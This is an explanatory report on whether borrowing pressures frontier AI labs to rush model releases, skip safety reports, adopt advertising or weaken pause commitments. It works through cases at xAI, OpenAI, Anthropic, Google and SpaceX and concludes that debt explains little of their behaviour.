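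Anthropic has also completed its IPO. It sold shares at $83, above its proposed range, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The shares closed 17% higher on November 19, their first day of trading (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls it the largest IPO in history. That ranking is based on the $75 billion SpaceX initially raised, but SpaceX's total would be $86.25 billion with the extra shares its underwriters could buy (Allmind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*).

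If about $79 billion of the proceeds went to Anthropic and the rest to shareholders who sold their own shares, the company would have roughly $210 billion, assuming it still had the cash it held in June. Its commitments come to $70.7 billion in the 12 months to September 2027 and a total of $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Its cash would cover the first year almost three times over. After that, the payments average about $117 billion a year, while its revenue in the third quarter was running at $68 billion a year. Anthropic has plenty of time, but it will have to grow a lot or raise more money to meet these commitments.

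### What haste caused by debt would look like

If debt made labs rush, a lab would release models more often after borrowing, publish safety reports that were thinner or late, and try harder to make money from its users. These changes should be strongest when the lab is short of cash and has a repayment due soon, and weaker at labs that raised similar sums by selling shares.

The next table sets four disputed decisions beside the nearest borrowing and share sales.

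| Decision | Date | Borrowing | Share sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI releases Grok 4 without a safety report | July 9, 2025 | $5 billion, nine days earlier | $5 billion, announced the same day as the debt |
| OpenAI announces advertising in ChatGPT | January 16, 2026 | Partners' debts near $100 billion in November 2025 | $122 billion, completed in March 2026 |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone | February 24, 2026 | Broadcom's notes agreement, five weeks later | $30 billion, 12 days earlier |
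| Anthropic announces its chip rental from SpaceX | May 6, 2026 | SpaceX's $20 billion bridge loan, nine weeks earlier | SpaceX's IPO, five weeks later |

In all four cases, the company sold shares within three months of the decision. Only xAI and SpaceX had recently borrowed large sums in their own names. These labs raise money so often that almost any decision will fall close to a deal, so the dates alone prove little.

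None of the labs was about to run out of money with a loan falling due, either. xAI's June 2025 debt ran until 2030, and SpaceX had 18 months to repay its bridge loan. No frontier lab seems to have been in the situation where the theory predicts the strongest effect yet.

### How quickly the labs released models

| Lab | Releases | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 2, Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok 4.1 | 188, 142, 131 |
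| OpenAI | GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | 97, 29 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5, 4.6 | 75, 111, 73 |

Between August 2024 and February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models more often than xAI, although as far as is known they had not drawn on their bank credit lines. After xAI borrowed, it took 131 days to follow Grok 4 with Grok 4.1, only 11 days less than the previous gap, and Grok 4.1 was a smaller update than Grok 4. xAI also missed Elon Musk's target of releasing Grok 5 by the end of 2025.

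Version numbers are a crude measure, because each lab decides what deserves a new one. But competition from Google fairly clearly explains the shortest gap in the table. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 to strong reviews, and within two weeks OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December.

### Grok 4's missing safety report

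On July 8, 2025, an earlier version of Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, some of them praising Hitler. xAI released Grok 4 the next day, along with a $300-a-month subscription. It did not publish a system card, a report on a new model's risks and safety test results. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. xAI published a short report on August 20, six weeks after the release.

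This case fits the debt explanation best. xAI had just borrowed at about 12% when it quickly launched an expensive product and left the safety paperwork for later. But interest on the new debt was only about $70 million over those six weeks, while the AI division's operating loss in 2025 averaged about $740 million every six weeks, so xAI would have badly needed revenue even without the new debt.

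xAI's habits were also older than its loans. It released Grok 3 in February 2025 without a system card, before it had taken on X's debts or borrowed the $5 billion. That month it published a draft of its safety policy and promised a revised version within three months, but it missed the deadline in May. Musk had announced before the June deal closed that Grok 4 would come out just after July 4. He has long promoted Grok as less restricted than other chatbots, so his own views are probably a large part of the explanation.

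xAI's safety reporting later improved while the company was still in debt. It published a safety report for Grok 4.1 on the day of the model's release in November 2025, when X and xAI were paying about $1.8 billion a year in interest. If interest payments had caused the missing report in July, they should have had the same effect in November. Public criticism seems to have affected xAI's reporting more than its debt did.

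Labs with hardly any debt have also cut corners:

- In May 2024, OpenAI squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, according to The Washington Post. It did not yet have a bank credit line.
- In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and took about three weeks to publish a safety report. Alphabet then had roughly $95 billion in cash and securities and about $11 billion of long-term debt.
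- In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, arguing that the model was not at the frontier. It had just agreed to raise $40 billion from investors led by SoftBank.

Google's record then improved as its debt grew. Alphabet sold more than $20 billion of bonds in early November 2025. About two weeks later it released Gemini 3 Pro, and this time published the safety documents the same day.

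### SpaceX's chip rental to Anthropic

In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built in Memphis to train Grok. SpaceX was selling a competitor the computing power that its own lab would otherwise have used. The contract has since grown a great deal, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, found by comparing the two companies' filings:

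| Term | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment once all capacity is running | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total if neither side leaves early | $43.75 billion to $46.25 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End date | May 2029 | Some time in 2029 |
| Earliest date to give notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for another |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

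Under the June terms, Anthropic would by now be committed to paying only about $3.75 billion. Under the October terms, it must pay until early April 2027 on one agreement and until the end of May on the other. The payments from December 2026, when Anthropic expects the full capacity to be ready, would alone total between $12 billion and $19 billion, depending on how the monthly payment is divided between the two agreements.

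The rental is important to SpaceX too. One customer provided 34.5% of the company's third-quarter revenue, or about $5.0 billion. SpaceX did not name the customer, but Bloomberg reported that it was Anthropic.

One month's rent at the June rate would have covered more than a year of interest on SpaceX's bridge loan, so SpaceX did not need to rent out a whole data centre just to pay its lenders. Its spending on new equipment was a much bigger reason to want the money.

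The debt explanation also fits the original terms poorly, because lenders prefer long contracts that the customer cannot cancel. Musk wrote in May that the deal was a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice, and that SpaceX had asked for the short term. SpaceX told US regulators that it could easily find other customers or use the chips for its own models if Anthropic left. The longer commitment in the October terms suits lenders better, and SpaceX was arranging tens of billions of dollars of chip financing later in the year, but Anthropic may equally have wanted a more secure supply.

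A simpler reason for the original deal is that xAI was struggling to use the chips. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of mismatched chips and delays in sending data between sites. Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026) adds that xAI had moved Grok's training to Colossus 2, which left much of the older site idle. By mid-May, the team that handles the first and largest stage of training had fewer than five people, down from more than 20 a year earlier.

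SpaceX was also about to sell shares to the public, and a contract worth $15 billion a year gave investors a reason to believe in its loss-making AI business. On June 5, a week before the IPO, it signed up Google for $920 million a month from October. But SpaceX kept signing customers after it had the IPO money, so the share sale cannot fully explain the deals. Reflection AI agreed to pay $150 million a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). In September, SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, described another deal worth $1.11 billion a month from December (The News International, 2026, *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer*).

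Renting out Colossus 1 brought in a lot of money but did not speed up Grok's development. If anything, it helped Anthropic, which was short of computing power, serve more customers and train its models sooner. Debt at one lab could therefore speed up development at another.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

In May 2024, Altman called advertising a last resort for OpenAI's business. By December 2024, the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said it was considering ads. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads on its free service and cheapest subscription, and began the tests in the United States in February.

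The announcement came two months after the Financial Times counted almost $100 billion of debt at OpenAI's partners, which rely on OpenAI's payments to repay it. In November 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI's revenue would have to keep growing to meet its computing commitments, though he did not mention advertising as the solution.

OpenAI had good reasons to sell ads even without these contracts. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and only around 5% of them paid. Ads could bring in money from the other 95%, whose questions cost OpenAI money to answer. During the "code red" in December, Altman postponed work on advertising so that staff could improve ChatGPT. A company desperate to pay its bills would probably not have delayed a new source of income, so at that point OpenAI was more worried about losing users to Google.

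Richer companies were the first to combine advertising with their AI products. Google began showing ads in its AI-written search summaries in the United States in October 2024, when it had far more cash than debt. Meta announced on October 1, 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose which ads they see. It sold $30 billion of bonds later that month, but personalised advertising had been its main business for well over a decade.

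Anthropic promised in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads. Like OpenAI, it had a bank credit line and large computing contracts, but it earned most of its money from businesses and had less to gain from advertising. How a lab makes its money seems to be a much better predictor of whether it sells ads than how much it owes.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safety measures it will take as its models become more capable. Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to pause training if it could not put the required measures in place, whatever other labs did. The new version dropped that commitment, which was Anthropic's strictest. Anthropic now promises to consider a delay mainly when it is ahead of its competitors and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. It also promises to disclose more by publishing regular reports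 on the risks of its models.

Lenders had little to do with this. Anthropic's bank credit line was only $2.5 billion, and it had raised $30 billion from investors 12 days earlier. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while its competitors raced ahead. That argument was also convenient for a company with a valuable business to protect, but it would apply just as well to a lab with no debt.

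Anthropic's computing contracts may have mattered more than its loans. During a pause it would still have to pay for its chips, although it could use many of them to serve customers. It had signed about $50 billion of future leases by the end of 2025. By November 2026 its total commitments had reached $900.9 billion, which would have made the old promise to pause much harder to keep.

The coming share sale is another possible influence. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its IPO filing on June 1, 2026, about three months after changing the policy. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the public version, because it wanted to look as normal as possible to investors. Mowshowitz also notes Anthropic's claim in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research. If that is true,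 a lab in Anthropic's position would find it hard to pause however it was funded.

In April 2026, however, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. One would expect this from a lab with plenty of cash and no loan to repay. But the model was also expensive to run and Anthropic was short of chips, so it gave up less than it seems by holding the model back.

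According to Rijo, Anthropic warned investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of AI that dramatically speeds up progress, which would trigger extra safety rules. If that happens, Anthropic will have to decide how strictly to apply those rules in a year when it owes more than $70 billion for computing.

### What executives and investors have said

No lender or lab executive is known to have said publicly that a loan or repayment date affected when a lab released a model. If this had happened, both sides would have good reason to keep quiet, since the lender could face lawsuits and the lab would look reckless.

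Executives have talked about the wider need for money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that a lab could go bankrupt if it bought computing power for growth that arrived even a year late. Amodei has also described the commercial pressure on Anthropic as enormous, and said that its safety work makes it harder to compete. Johnsen said that SpaceX's latest hosting deal made him more confident of reaching its goal of $100 billion in revenue. These remarks are about growth and fixed costs, not lenders.

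The clearest example of investors changing what a lab did comes from equity financing. When SoftBank led OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in March 2025, the terms let SoftBank cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI, which had wanted to restructure anyway, completed the process in October. This mattered for safety because it redefined the nonprofit's control over the company. No lender is known to have made a similar amount of money conditional on how a lab is run.

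### Why five companies cannot settle the question

xAI had the most debt for its size in 2025 and arguably the weakest safety reporting of the five companies. If debt had no effect at all, and each of the five was equally likely to have the weakest reporting, the most indebted one would still come last one time in five.

The companies also differ in ways unrelated to borrowing. xAI was the youngest lab and was trying to catch up, and one man controlled it. Google and Meta make large profits from advertising, while Anthropic sells mostly to businesses. With only five companies, no statistical method could separate the effect of debt from the effects of these other differences.

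Comparing one lab before and after a change in its debt avoids some of these problems. SpaceX paid off xAI's lenders in March 2026. If pressure from the lenders had been making xAI careless, its testing and reporting should have improved afterwards. But within a few months xAI also got a new parent company, lost many of its senior researchers and became part of a record share sale. Any change in its testing or reporting could have come from one of those events instead.
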